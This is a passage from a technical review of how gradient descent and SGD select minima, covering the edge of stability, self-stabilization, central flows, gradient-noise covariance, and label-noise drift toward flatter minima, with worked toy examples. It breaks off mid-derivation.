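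With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The parameters then oscillated along the top Hessian eigenvector, and the oscillations grew, as expected from the factor 1 − ηλ. After about 215 steps, they made the loss spike. In this phase, called the edge of stability, the loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones, whereas a quadratic loss would have diverged. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

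To test whether the step size was holding the sharpness down, Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered around 200. At step 6,000 they cut η to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began to rise, stopping at the new limit of 300. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence for the part of the selection claim that concerns step size.

On standard networks, the limit of 2/η constrains sharpness at ordinary step sizes. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit on that path, gradient descent would need η under 0.0009, which they consider unreasonably small. Smaller steps also slow training. In one comparison with cross-entropy loss, a run that never reached its limit needed 3,700 steps, while a run with a larger step size needed 1,000.

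Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops late in training because the second derivatives of that loss approach zero as the network becomes more confident. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, and sharpness levels off there. With small batches, sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

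Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, and they made no claim that it affects generalization. They measured curvature and training loss, which are evidence only about which minima training selects.

### How gradient descent recovers

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training does not diverge using the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the Hessian changes with the parameters. A quadratic approximation cannot explain this because its curvature is the same everywhere.

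Let S be the sharpness and e the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The third derivative of the loss, taken twice along e, is a vector that gives the rate at which the curvature along e changes as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues show that this vector is ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness. Near a point where the sharpness is 2/η, they track the displacement x along e and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

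The cycle begins with x small. Each step moves against ∇L, which in neural networks usually increases the sharpness S, so α = −∇L·∇S is usually positive and S rises by about ηα per step.

Once y is positive, the swings along e grow. Each step turns x into

−(1 + ηy)x

With a step size of η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, each gradient step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − 0.01 × 210 = −1.1, so the swings double in size in a little over seven steps.

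As the swings grow, the third derivative starts to matter. The gradient at a point displaced by x along e contains the extra term ½x²∇S. This term is the same on both sides of the valley, so it doesn't cancel as x changes sign, and since each step moves against the gradient, it pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. With β for the squared length of ∇S, the sharpness changes in each step by

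η(α − ½βx²)

The curvature starts to fall when |x| exceeds √(2α/β). It soon drops below 2/η, which makes the factor 1 + ηy less than 1, so the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. After a change of variables, these are the equations ecologists use for predator and prey populations, which rise and fall in turn without growing out of control.

A simple version of this effect occurs in the running example, where a swing across the valley also lowers the curvature by an amount that depends on the square of the error.

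Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent approximately solves the problem of lowering the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They compare its path with a constrained path, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest stable point. They prove that the two paths stay close if, among other conditions, only one eigenvalue exceeds the limit and α stays positive along the constrained path. The condition on α means that the theory assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain it.

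The constraint applies throughout late training, so it narrows the choice of minimum more than a test at the end point would. The loss gradient still determines where the parameters go within the stable region, so two runs from different starting points can obey the same constraint and end at different minima.

### The average path

Knowing the average of the swings may be enough to predict where training goes. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) replace the jagged path with a smooth one through its middle, which they call the central flow.

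The case with one unstable direction follows from the formulas above. Averaged over the swings, the gradient is ∇L + ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². While the sharpness sits at the limit, the average movement must leave it unchanged, and that requires σ² = 2α/β. The average velocity is then

−∇L − (α/β)∇S

The average path follows ordinary gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. From then on, it follows gradient flow with the movement toward higher sharpness removed, which limits the curvature.

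The derivation is informal, but it gives numerical predictions. Cohen and colleagues found that central flows track the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks over long stretches of training. The loss along the flow falls steadily, while the actual loss is higher and uneven because the swings add to it. They also tested a popular earlier correction for finite steps, which adds a penalty on the length of the gradient to gradient flow. They found that it improves little on plain gradient flow before the edge of stability and fails once training gets there.

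Central flows describe only full-batch training, and extending them to SGD remains an open problem. They also take the shape of the loss as given, so they leave progressive sharpening unexplained. Without progressive sharpening, the curvature would never reach the stability limit.

### Rotating eigenvectors

Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, attribute the flattening to rotation of the top eigenvectors. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and followed single episodes of instability. In one, the sharpness reached the limit at epoch 131 and fell abruptly around epoch 149, and training was stable again by epoch 154. During such episodes, the top eigenvectors turned away from their earlier directions. Cutting the step size to a fifth reversed the rotation, and raising it strengthened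 the rotation.

For a loss that depends on the product of two parameters, they derive an exact formula for the direction of the top eigenvector and an approximate one for how a step changes it. The approximate formula again contains the factor 1 − η²r², where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. In the running example, the top eigenvector at a minimum (u, v) points along (v, u). Its angle from the v-axis is about 13 degrees at the end point of gradient flow from (2, 0) and about 43 degrees at the end point for η = 0.6. The eigenvector turns here because u² − v² shrinks, which also flattens the minimum, so the rotation is not a separate cause of the flattening.

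For larger networks, Wang and Roberts use a random model in which a number representing higher-order curvature goes up or down by chance, in larger jumps the farther the sharpness is above the limit. The number stops changing once training is stable. Runs then accumulate in flat regions, because a run that reaches one stays there while the others keep moving. Wang and Roberts assume the random jumps and the stopping rule and do not derive them from a network's loss.

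Self-stabilization does not depend on chance, since the swings themselves push toward lower sharpness. Wang and Roberts report that the ordinary gradient step often points toward lower sharpness during an instability, and they take this as a sign of effects beyond the top eigenvalue. But the equations of Damian and colleagues also predict this, because the term ½x²∇S dominates when the swings are large, and a gradient step from the current point then moves toward lower sharpness. The rotation experiments show that larger steps produce more turning and more flattening together, so they do not distinguish between the two accounts.

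### Low norm against low sharpness

The flattest minima on the curve uv = 1 also have the smallest norm, since u² + v² is both the sharpness and the squared length of the parameter vector. In neural networks, the flattest minima need not have the smallest norm. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* measured sharpness and norm across a range of step sizes, mostly in a network with three dense layers of 200 ReLU neurons. The training data were the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Every run in a comparison started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss, so only the step size differed.

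As the step size η increased above a critical value, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η and the sum of absolute weights grew roughly in proportion to η. The critical value is about 2 divided by the highest sharpness on the path of gradient flow. The Euclidean and nuclear norms grew too. The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, with tanh in place of ReLU, with squared and cross-entropy loss, and on the full data sets.

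Lower sharpness did not always give a better test result. On the MNIST subset with squared loss, the test loss was U-shaped and was lowest at an intermediate step size. On the CIFAR-10 subset, the U-shape was weaker with cross-entropy loss and absent with squared loss. Step sizes below the critical one never gave the best test result, so some restriction on sharpness helped in these comparisons. In the runs with a U-shape, the sharpness kept falling as η grew past its best value. Because the norm and the sharpness change together, the experiments cannot show which of them affects the test loss.

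The same study also analyzes a small model in which the two preferences lead to different solutions. The model is a diagonal network that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … and is trained with a squared loss on a single example. When the inputs are positive, the solution with the smallest sum of the wᵢ² puts all the weight on the largest input. The sharpness at a minimum is 4 Σ xᵢ²wᵢ², so the solution with the lowest sharpness puts all the weight on the smallest input.

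To see how this affects predictions, suppose the true rule adds two inputs, and the training example has input (1, 2) and target 3. The test error in the table is half the mean squared error on new inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

| Solution (w₁², w₂²) | Sum of wᵢ² | Sharpness | Stable for η below | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm, (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.625 |
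| True rule, (1, 1) | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness, (3, 0) | 3 | 12 | 0.167 | 2.5 |

Training misses the true rule when the step size is very small or very large. Very small steps from small starting weights lead close to (0, 1.5). If larger steps always ended exactly at the stability limit, the test error would fall to 0 at η = 0.1, then rise to 0.43 at η = 0.12 and 2.5 at η = 0.167, a U-shape like the one on MNIST. Above η = 0.1, the stability limit excludes the best solution.

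Here the solution with the smallest norm does better than the one with the lowest sharpness, but which one does better depends on the task. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* also gives a toy classification problem in which one class is a single point at the origin and the other lies on a sphere around it. The flattest classifier can do better on this problem than the one with the largest margin, because its boundary passes through the origin and leaves more room for the class on the sphere.

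### Training that gets too flat too early

If a little more flatness sometimes helps, it may be worth trying the largest step size that training allows. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this. At every step, the method doubles or halves the step size to find roughly the largest one that keeps the loss under a reference value, which is set high enough to let the loss rise temporarily. As a result, training operates at the edge of stability from the start.

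They trained image classifiers on 5,000 images each, mostly with squared loss averaged over the K outputs, one for each class. The sharpness of a network trained with this loss can never drop below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. Raising the bias of one output in the last layer raises that output by the same amount for every image, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is 2/K. That second derivative is a diagonal entry of the Hessian. The sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is at least as large as any diagonal entry.

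Within about 100 steps, several runs reached the loss of a network that gives every class the same score, and then they stopped learning. A residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, stayed near a loss of 0.09, which corresponds to a score of 0.1 for every class. A convolutional network on 26 classes of handwritten letters got stuck in the same way. In at least one layer of these networks, more than 95% of the neurons gave outputs near zero. The gradients for the hidden layers fell to around 0.0001, so those layers hardly changed. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which means the networks were close to saddle points, not at minima.

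Other runs came close to the lowest sharpness only later in training, for example after 1,200 steps, and did not quite reach it. These runs often achieved a low training loss and high test accuracy.

Galli and colleagues then capped the step size just below K. At η = K the stability limit equals 2/K, so only the flattest points are stable. A slightly smaller step size makes slightly sharper valleys stable too. With the cap, runs that had got stuck trained successfully. They often reached a lower training loss and better test accuracy than runs using a rival method that sets its step size from second derivatives.

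The stuck runs show that a network can have low sharpness without having learned anything. They are weaker evidence about the usual generalization claim, which compares minima that fit the training data equally well. Galli and colleagues make the same point about comparing networks with different training losses. They also caution that 5,000 training images are too few to settle the differences in test accuracy, and they have not explained why large steps lead to these saddle points so quickly.

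## What does the noise of small batches change?

The gradient noise of small batches makes SGD unstable at some minima where full-batch gradient descent could settle. It can also keep the parameters moving along the set of minima after the loss has stopped falling. Both effects depend on how large the noise is in each direction.

### Noise is largest in steep directions

If SGD draws the B examples of a batch independently, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise is

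C = (1/B) [(1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ]

For any unit vector e, the number eᵀCe is the variance of the batch gradient along e.

The two-target version of the running example, with targets 0.5 and 1.5, shows the typical pattern. At a minimum, where uv = 1, the full gradient is zero, but a batch of one example gives the gradient 0.5·(v, u) or −0.5·(v, u). The noise therefore points entirely along (v, u), the steepest direction, and has no component along the curve of minima. Its covariance is 0.25 times the Hessian, so its total variance increases with sharpness, from 0.5 at (1, 1) to 2.28 at the sharper minimum (3, 1/3).

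Something similar holds for larger models trained with squared error. The gradient of one example is its error times the gradient of the network's output. At a minimum that fits every example, the Hessian is the average outer product of these same output gradients. A direction in which the outputs change quickly is thus both steep and noisy. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, start from the rough approximation

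C ≈ 2L·H/B

which assumes that an example's error has little to do with its output gradient and that the full gradient is small. According to this formula, the noise grows with the loss and disappears at a minimum with zero loss. The running example with a single target behaves this way, since at uv = 1 every batch gradient is zero. With two conflicting targets, the loss never falls below 1/8 and the noise never stops.

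### How closely the noise matches the Hessian

For cross-entropy loss, several earlier analyses assumed that C is proportional to H near the end of training. The argument requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the true probabilities of the labels. But each training image has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights. The units also differ, since multiplying the loss by 2 doubles H but quadruples C.

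Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. In one fully connected layer of each network, with about 2,500 weights, they compared the noise variance Cᵢᵢ along each leading Hessian eigenvector with the corresponding eigenvalue Hᵢᵢ. The variance followed a power law, Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ. The table gives the fitted exponents γ for the runs with ten classes.

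| Network and data | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

When runs with three and six classes are included, γ ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy. At γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

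In their explanation, replacing one example in a batch with a similar one has the same effect on a layer's output as a small change to the layer's weights. That weight change alters the example's gradient by about the example's Hessian times the change. The variance of the gradient therefore depends on the average of the squared per-example curvatures, whereas H contains their plain average. This puts γ between 1 and 2 if no example has negative curvature. In the cross-entropy runs, the examples with the largest curvature also lined up best with the steep directions of the full loss. When Zhang, Yang and Tu artificially gave those examples equal curvature, γ fell toward 1.

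The exponent γ varies across a network's layers. In a network with four hidden layers, it fell from the input side toward the output side, and the layers together need not follow one power law. Of the theories below, the stability result of Wu, Wang and Su requires only that enough of the noise lies in steep directions, while the results on label noise use exact proportionality, which holds there because of how the noise arises.

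### A tighter stability limit

Even without label noise, small batches can make a minimum unstable. Take a linear model with two weights and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both targets 0. The loss is ¼(w₁² + w₂²), its sharpness is ½, and full-batch gradient descent converges for any learning rate η below 4. With a batch of one example, each step multiplies one weight by 1 − η and leaves the other unchanged, so SGD converges only if η is below 2. At η = 3, a full-batch step multiplies both weights by −0.5 and approaches the minimum, while an SGD step multiplies one of them by −2 and moves away.

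For least squares with inputs of equal length, the step-size limit for single-example SGD is 2 divided by the trace of the Hessian, as Bach (2026) explains in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*. The trace here is 1, so the limit is 2.

Wu, Wang and Su derived a limit for nonlinear models, trained with squared error, near a minimum with zero loss. It applies to the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues:

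‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η)·√(B/μ₀)

The number μ₀ measures how strongly the noise concentrates in steep directions. It is 1 if C equals 2L·H/B exactly.

The proof finds a lower bound on the expected loss after one step. Near the minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so noise with covariance C adds ½η²·tr(HC) to the expected loss, where tr is the trace. Since the noise is proportional to the current loss, this term is at least η²μ₀‖H‖_F²/B times that loss. Without the noise, the loss after the step would still be at least zero, so each step multiplies the expected loss by at least this factor. If the factor exceeds 1, the expected loss grows exponentially, however small it was at the start.

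In the example with two weights, ‖H‖_F is 0.707 and μ₀ is ½, so the bound gives η ≤ 2, which is the true limit. In general the bound is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof ignores the full-batch part of the step.

Suppose η = 0.1, B = 100 and μ₀ = 1. SGD is then stable only at minima where the Frobenius norm of the Hessian is at most 100. Full-batch gradient descent only requires each eigenvalue to be below 20, so it can settle at a minimum with 50 eigenvalues of 19. SGD would leave that minimum because the Frobenius norm there is 134. Stability under small batches thus restricts the steep directions jointly rather than one at a time.

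To test this, Wu, Wang and Su ran gradient descent until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD with the same step size. The minimum was stable for gradient descent, so any escape had to come from the noise. In every model they tested this way, SGD reached a region of high loss within about 10 steps. They also trained VGG and residual networks with SGD on the full CIFAR-10 training set and compared the final Frobenius norm with the bound. The two were close for some networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and closer at smaller batch sizes. The alignment μ₀ stayed clearly positive and hardly changed with network size.

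Noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all parameters would be much less effective. Wu, Wang and Su derived a limit for this case that loosens as the number of parameters grows, because most of the noise then falls in flat directions, where it does not raise the loss. Noise that does not grow with the loss cannot cause an exponential escape. If η is below the full-batch limit, such noise raises the expected loss by at most a fixed amount per step.

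### Curvature measured on batches

The bound of Wu, Wang and Su concerns minima with zero loss, but small batches already limit curvature earlier in training. Although the sharpness of the full loss does not level off at a fixed value under SGD, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different measure that does level off. For each possible batch, let g be its gradient and H_B the Hessian of its loss. They define

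Batch Sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²]

where E is the average over batches. It measures how curved the batch's own loss is in the direction in which SGD is about to move.

In the two-weight case, a batch of one example has curvature 1 along its own gradient, so the Batch Sharpness is 1, while the sharpness of the full loss is ½. Setting 2/η equal to 1 again gives the limit η = 2. When every batch contains both examples, Batch Sharpness equals the sharpness of the full loss.

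Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch Sharpness rose early in training and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size and step size η they tried. The sharpness of the full loss stopped rising at about the same time, but at a lower level. This level was always lower for smaller batches.

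Andreyev and Beneventano also changed settings in the middle of a run. When they reduced the batch size B without changing the step size η, the loss spiked and the full-batch sharpness ended lower. Neither should have happened if stability depended on the full-batch sharpness, which was already below 2/η. When they reduced η, Batch Sharpness and full-batch sharpness both rose again. Batch Sharpness settled at the new limit, but full-batch sharpness stayed below the level it would have reached with the smaller step size from the start. Full-batch sharpness therefore depends on the history of the run as well as on η and B, and they found no simple formula for it.

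Some quantities come out near 2/η whenever SGD fluctuates around a fixed point, even in flat regions, so a value near 2/η is weak evidence by itself. The spikes are better evidence. Increasing η or decreasing B after Batch Sharpness had reached the limit drove the parameters out of the region, whereas changing η or B earlier only altered the size of the fluctuations. For a locally quadratic loss, the average squared gradient provably grows exponentially once Batch Sharpness is slightly above 2/η.

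A further test compared SGD with a batch size of 16 to full-batch gradient descent with artificial noise. Randomly weighting the training examples, which changes the Hessian from step to step as batches do, also kept the sharpness of the full loss well below 2/η. With Gaussian noise added to the gradient, sharpness rose to 2/η, as in training without noise, whether the noise was equal in all parameters or matched the variance of SGD noise in each one. Variation in curvature between batches, rather than random motion alone, therefore tightens the limit on sharpness.

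These results support the selection claim when curvature is measured on batches rather than on the full loss. The experiments cover only image classification with plain SGD, and Andreyev and Beneventano do not test whether Batch Sharpness predicts performance on new data.

### Slow drift along the set of minima

Stability only excludes minima that are too sharp, but noise that persists at a minimum moves the parameters among the stable minima. Theorists study this mostly with label noise, which adds a new random error to the training target at every step.

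The two-target example with a batch size of 1 has label noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5. A step in which uv differs from the sampled target by e multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e². At a minimum, e is ±0.5, so every step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²σ². With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9975, and u² − v² halves in about 277 steps.

Gradient flow from (2, 0) reaches a minimum with u² − v² = 4 and sharpness 4.47 and stays there. With label noise, on average at most about 8% of u² − v² remains after another 1,000 steps, and the sharpness is close to 2. This drift barely affects the training loss, because the parameters stay near the curve uv = 1. For a batch of size B, the noise variance is σ²/B, so the drift takes B times as many steps.

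An actual run drifts faster because earlier noisy steps leave uv a little away from 1, which adds to the average of e². At η = 0.1, this speeds up the drift by 29% where the sharpness is 4.47 and by 11% where it is 2.

Noise that averages to zero can cause a steady drift because it keeps the parameters swinging across the valley. As in self-stabilization, a displacement x along a steep direction pushes the parameters toward lower curvature with a strength proportional to ½x². The size of the swings follows from a least-squares calculation by Peyré (2026), in *The covariance of SGD iterates*. Steep directions receive more noise, but they also pull back harder, and for small η the two cancel. With a loss of half the squared error, the variance of the displacement is about ησ²/2 in every direction. Adding up the directions gives a drift that lowers

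(ησ²/4)·tr H

which is also the average amount by which the swings raise the loss.

### From one example to neural networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved the first general result of this kind in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. For a smooth model trained with squared error and label noise, a point with zero training error attracts SGD exactly when no nearby zero-error point has a smaller average squared length of the output gradients. At zero error, this average is proportional to the Hessian trace. They describe training as fitting the data quickly, then lowering the trace much more slowly.

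One of their experiments used matrix sensing, in which the model must recover a hidden matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix was 100 by 100 with rank 5, and the model saw 2,500 measurements. Training started from the identity matrix, so the starting weights were not small. The training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. The test error stayed high without noise but fell to zero with it, on a slower timescale proportional to 1/η². Earlier results had obtained low-rank solutions only from small starting weights, which were not needed with label noise.

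The theorem of Blanc and colleagues is local, as it follows the parameters only over a distance that vanishes with the step size. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to whole trajectories. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where a stationary point is one with zero gradient, and

λ = ησ²/B, R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

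The sum runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian. For small η, R is about a quarter of the Hessian trace, which gives the drift of the running example. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, the term for the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum. The logarithm also reproduces the running example's speed-ups of 29% and 11%.

The proof assumes a smooth model, a start close to a minimum with nearly zero loss, a step size safely below the stability limit, and a loss that is not too flat near its minima. It guarantees only a stationary point of L + λR, which need not be the flattest minimum. For two-layer networks, *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that the drift from any starting point reaches the lowest Hessian trace among all zero-loss solutions, given small enough steps and additional assumptions on the activation function.

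Damian, Ma and Lee tested the idea by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Full-batch gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy. They then continued training with SGD, randomly flipping 20% of the labels at each step, and matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start. They also started from a deliberately bad solution with 48% test accuracy, made by first training on random labels, and came within 1% of the same baseline.

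The Hessian trace fell as the test accuracy rose, and larger steps strengthened the effect. This is good evidence that label noise moves networks along the set of minima toward flatter ones. It is weaker evidence that flatness improves generalization, since the flipped labels could lower the trace and also improve the network in other ways.

### Ordinary batches and the modified loss

Practitioners do not usually add label noise. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyzed ordinary SGD that passes through the data in random order. They found that its average position after one epoch is close to that of gradient flow on a modified loss:

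L + (η/4) × the average of |∇L_k|² over the batches k

Here L_k is the loss on batch k. The average squared length of the batch gradient is called the gradient fluctuation below.

Two batches are enough to see where the extra term comes from. Let their gradients at the starting point be g₁ and g₂ and their Hessians H₁ and H₂. If SGD uses batch 1 first, it computes the second gradient at a point that has already moved by −ηg₁. That gradient is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the total movement over the epoch is

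−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

Averaged over both orders of the two batches, the second term becomes ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). Gradient flow on the ordinary loss for the same length of time gives ½η²(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂), which also contains H₁g₁ and H₂g₂. SGD lacks these two terms because it uses each batch only once per epoch, and their absence has the same effect as adding a penalty on |g₁|² + |g₂|² to the loss.

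The fluctuation is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. When the batch contains every example, the variance is zero and only the squared length remains, which is the gradient penalty that failed at the edge of stability in tests by Cohen, Damian and colleagues. With small batches, the variance dominates and grows in proportion to η/B. In the two-target example, the fluctuation at a minimum is σ²(u² + v²), so the modified loss gives the same drift as the label-noise theory.

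The derivation averages over all orders of a fixed set of batches, so it does not describe any single run. It also drops higher-order terms, which requires η times the number of batches per epoch to be small. For CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and η = 0.1, that product is 39, so Smith, Dherin and colleagues call the approximation extreme. They still report that, when the step size is small, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss can raise test accuracy to the level reached with larger step sizes.

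If a network can fit every example exactly, the gradient fluctuation is zero at every zero-loss minimum. The term therefore doesn't favor one of these minima over another, and it can affect the outcome only before training reaches one. Label noise, however, continues to act after the network has fitted the data.

### The form of the noise matters

The drift depends on the noise as well as the curvature of the loss. Suppose we replace label noise in the running example with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in u and v. This noise adds the same amount to the averages of u² and v² at a minimum of the loss, so the average of u² − v² does not change. But the noise now has a component along the curve, so individual runs wander in both directions. Sharpness grows with the size of u² − v², so the average sharpness of the runs rises as they spread out.

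In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) give a general theory that covers both kinds of noise. They let η go to zero and run SGD for a number of steps proportional to 1/η², which is how long the drift takes. They follow the point that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters, because this removes the fast swings and leaves only the slow movement along the set of minima. In the running example, that point is determined by u² − v².

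When the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, as with label noise, the parameters move smoothly along the set of minima and always lower the Hessian trace. When the noise is equal in all directions, they take a random walk along this set that tends to lower the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. These results require the minima to form a smooth set with the same number of steep directions everywhere.

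With other kinds of noise, SGD may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian, Ma and Lee constructed an example in which SGD with ordinary batches cycles forever.

The kind of noise can determine whether a model learns the right function. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied sparse regression with more weights than examples, using a model whose regression weights are squares of its parameters. They proved that SGD with label noise recovers the sparse rule, while SGD with Gaussian noise ends at dense solutions that fit the training data but predict poorly. Li, Wang and Arora showed that for a κ-sparse rule in d dimensions, label noise needs on the order of κ log d examples from almost any starting point, whereas gradient descent needs small starting weights to succeed with so few.

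### Diagonal networks and the loss summed over the run

Diagonal linear networks show what ordinary batch noise can do, even though the noise vanishes by the end of training. In these networks, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and the parameters all start at the same value α, which determines how sparse the solution reached by gradient flow is. Gradient flow keeps each product aᵢbᵢ at α².

An SGD step on one example with input x and prediction error e multiplies aᵢ by 1 − 2ηexᵢ and bᵢ by 1 + 2ηexᵢ. The product aᵢbᵢ is therefore multiplied by

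1 − 4η²e²xᵢ²

Since e² is twice the loss on that example, each step shrinks the product by a fraction proportional to the current loss. Suppose for simplicity that every input number is 1 or −1. With small steps, aᵢbᵢ ends near α² exp(−8η²S), where S is the sum of the losses on the examples SGD used. The ratio aᵢ/bᵢ changes almost as it does under gradient flow. SGD therefore ends near the solution that gradient flow would reach from the smaller starting value α exp(−4η²S).

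Pesme and colleagues (2021) proved in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* that, in a continuous-time model of SGD, the end point depends on the loss summed over the entire run. When the loss falls more slowly, the sum is larger and the solution is sparser. Two runs can therefore reach different minima because one trained more slowly, and measuring curvature at the end points would not reveal this cause.

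*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even et al., 2023) extended the analysis to finite step sizes. Larger steps help SGD find sparse solutions but can prevent full-batch gradient descent from finding them. In full-batch training, aᵢbᵢ shrinks most for the weights with the largest gradients. Early in training on a sparse problem, these tend to be the weights that matter, so the shrinkage holds back their growth. SGD's random sampling of examples spreads the shrinkage more evenly across weights.

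With label noise the errors never stop, so the products aᵢbᵢ keep shrinking and the starting value no longer matters. For input (1, 2) and target 5, the solutions lie on a line between (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), and the smallest possible Hessian trace at each one is 20 + 8w₂. Label noise therefore leads to (5, 0), the flattest solution, while gradient flow from tiny weights ends near (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse but use different inputs, so the flatter one is wrong if the true rule depends only on the second input.

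### Is the noise necessary?

Geiping and colleagues matched a strong SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training. Batch noise is therefore not essential for good test results, although the 76% test accuracy of Damian, Ma and Lee's full-batch network seems to suggest that it is. Besides training longer and clipping the gradient, Geiping and colleagues penalized the squared length of gradients computed on blocks of the training data. The modified loss of Smith, Dherin and colleagues contains the same kind of term.

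Random sampling is therefore not necessary for good test accuracy on this data set. The effects of small batches may still matter, because the penalty deliberately restores one of them, the pressure to keep batch gradients small. A gradient computed on a block also contains information about how the examples differ, which the gradient of the full loss does not. The experiment separates this pressure from the randomness of SGD and suggests that the pressure accounts for at least part of the benefit. It does not show how large that part is, because the longer training and the clipping also contributed.

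## Does SGD seek flat minima or minima with little gradient noise?

The modified loss for ordinary batches penalizes the gradient fluctuation, which is the average squared length of the batch gradient. In the label-noise theories, SGD instead lowers the Hessian trace. The two quantities are proportional in the running example, but in a network with several outputs, penalizing one can favor different minima than penalizing the other.

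### Two ways to add up the same terms

Take a network with several outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, trained with half the squared error. Suppose that at its minima the only remaining errors are random noise in the targets, which does not depend on the input and is uncorrelated between outputs. Let Tⱼ be the squared length of the gradient of fⱼ, averaged over the training inputs, and let σⱼ² be the variance of the noise in target j. For batches of one example,

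Hessian trace = Σ Tⱼ and gradient fluctuation = Σ σⱼ² Tⱼ

Using a batch of size B divides the fluctuation by B. If the noise is equal across outputs, the two sums are proportional, so the flattest minimum also has the least fluctuation. If one target is much noisier than the others, a minimum can have low fluctuation because the noisy output is insensitive to the parameters, even if the other outputs are very sensitive to them.

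A model with one output has only one σⱼ, so the two quantities can rank its minima differently only if some inputs have noisier targets than others. The running example has one output and one input, so it cannot show a difference at any noise level. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that earlier theories of label noise treat only models with one output.

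### An exactly solvable model

Xu and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply the input x by D weight matrices in turn. The targets are Vx plus noise, where V is a linear rule called the teacher. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. All the minima compute the same function, Vx, but their traces differ and have no upper limit, because one layer can grow while another shrinks.

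They minimize the modified loss and let the step size η go to zero, rather than following SGD step by step. This leaves the minima with the least gradient fluctuation. Their theorem gives the Hessian's trace at these minima in closed form and shows that its eigenvalues are the same at all of them. So if SGD does minimize the modified loss, it ends at the same sharpness from any starting point.

The case of two layers, two inputs and two outputs is small enough to check by hand. Let the teacher copy each input to the matching output, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1. Up to a rotation of the hidden layer, hidden unit j receives input j with weight aⱼ and feeds output j with weight bⱼ, where aⱼbⱼ = 1. The other four weights are zero, but their gradients are not. The Hessian has four nonzero eigenvalues, one for each pair of an output i and a hidden unit j:

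bᵢ² + aⱼ²

This has the same form as the sharpness u² + v² in the running example. The trace is the sum of all four, 2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²), and is smallest, at 8, when every aⱼ and bⱼ equals 1.

Minimizing the fluctuation instead gives

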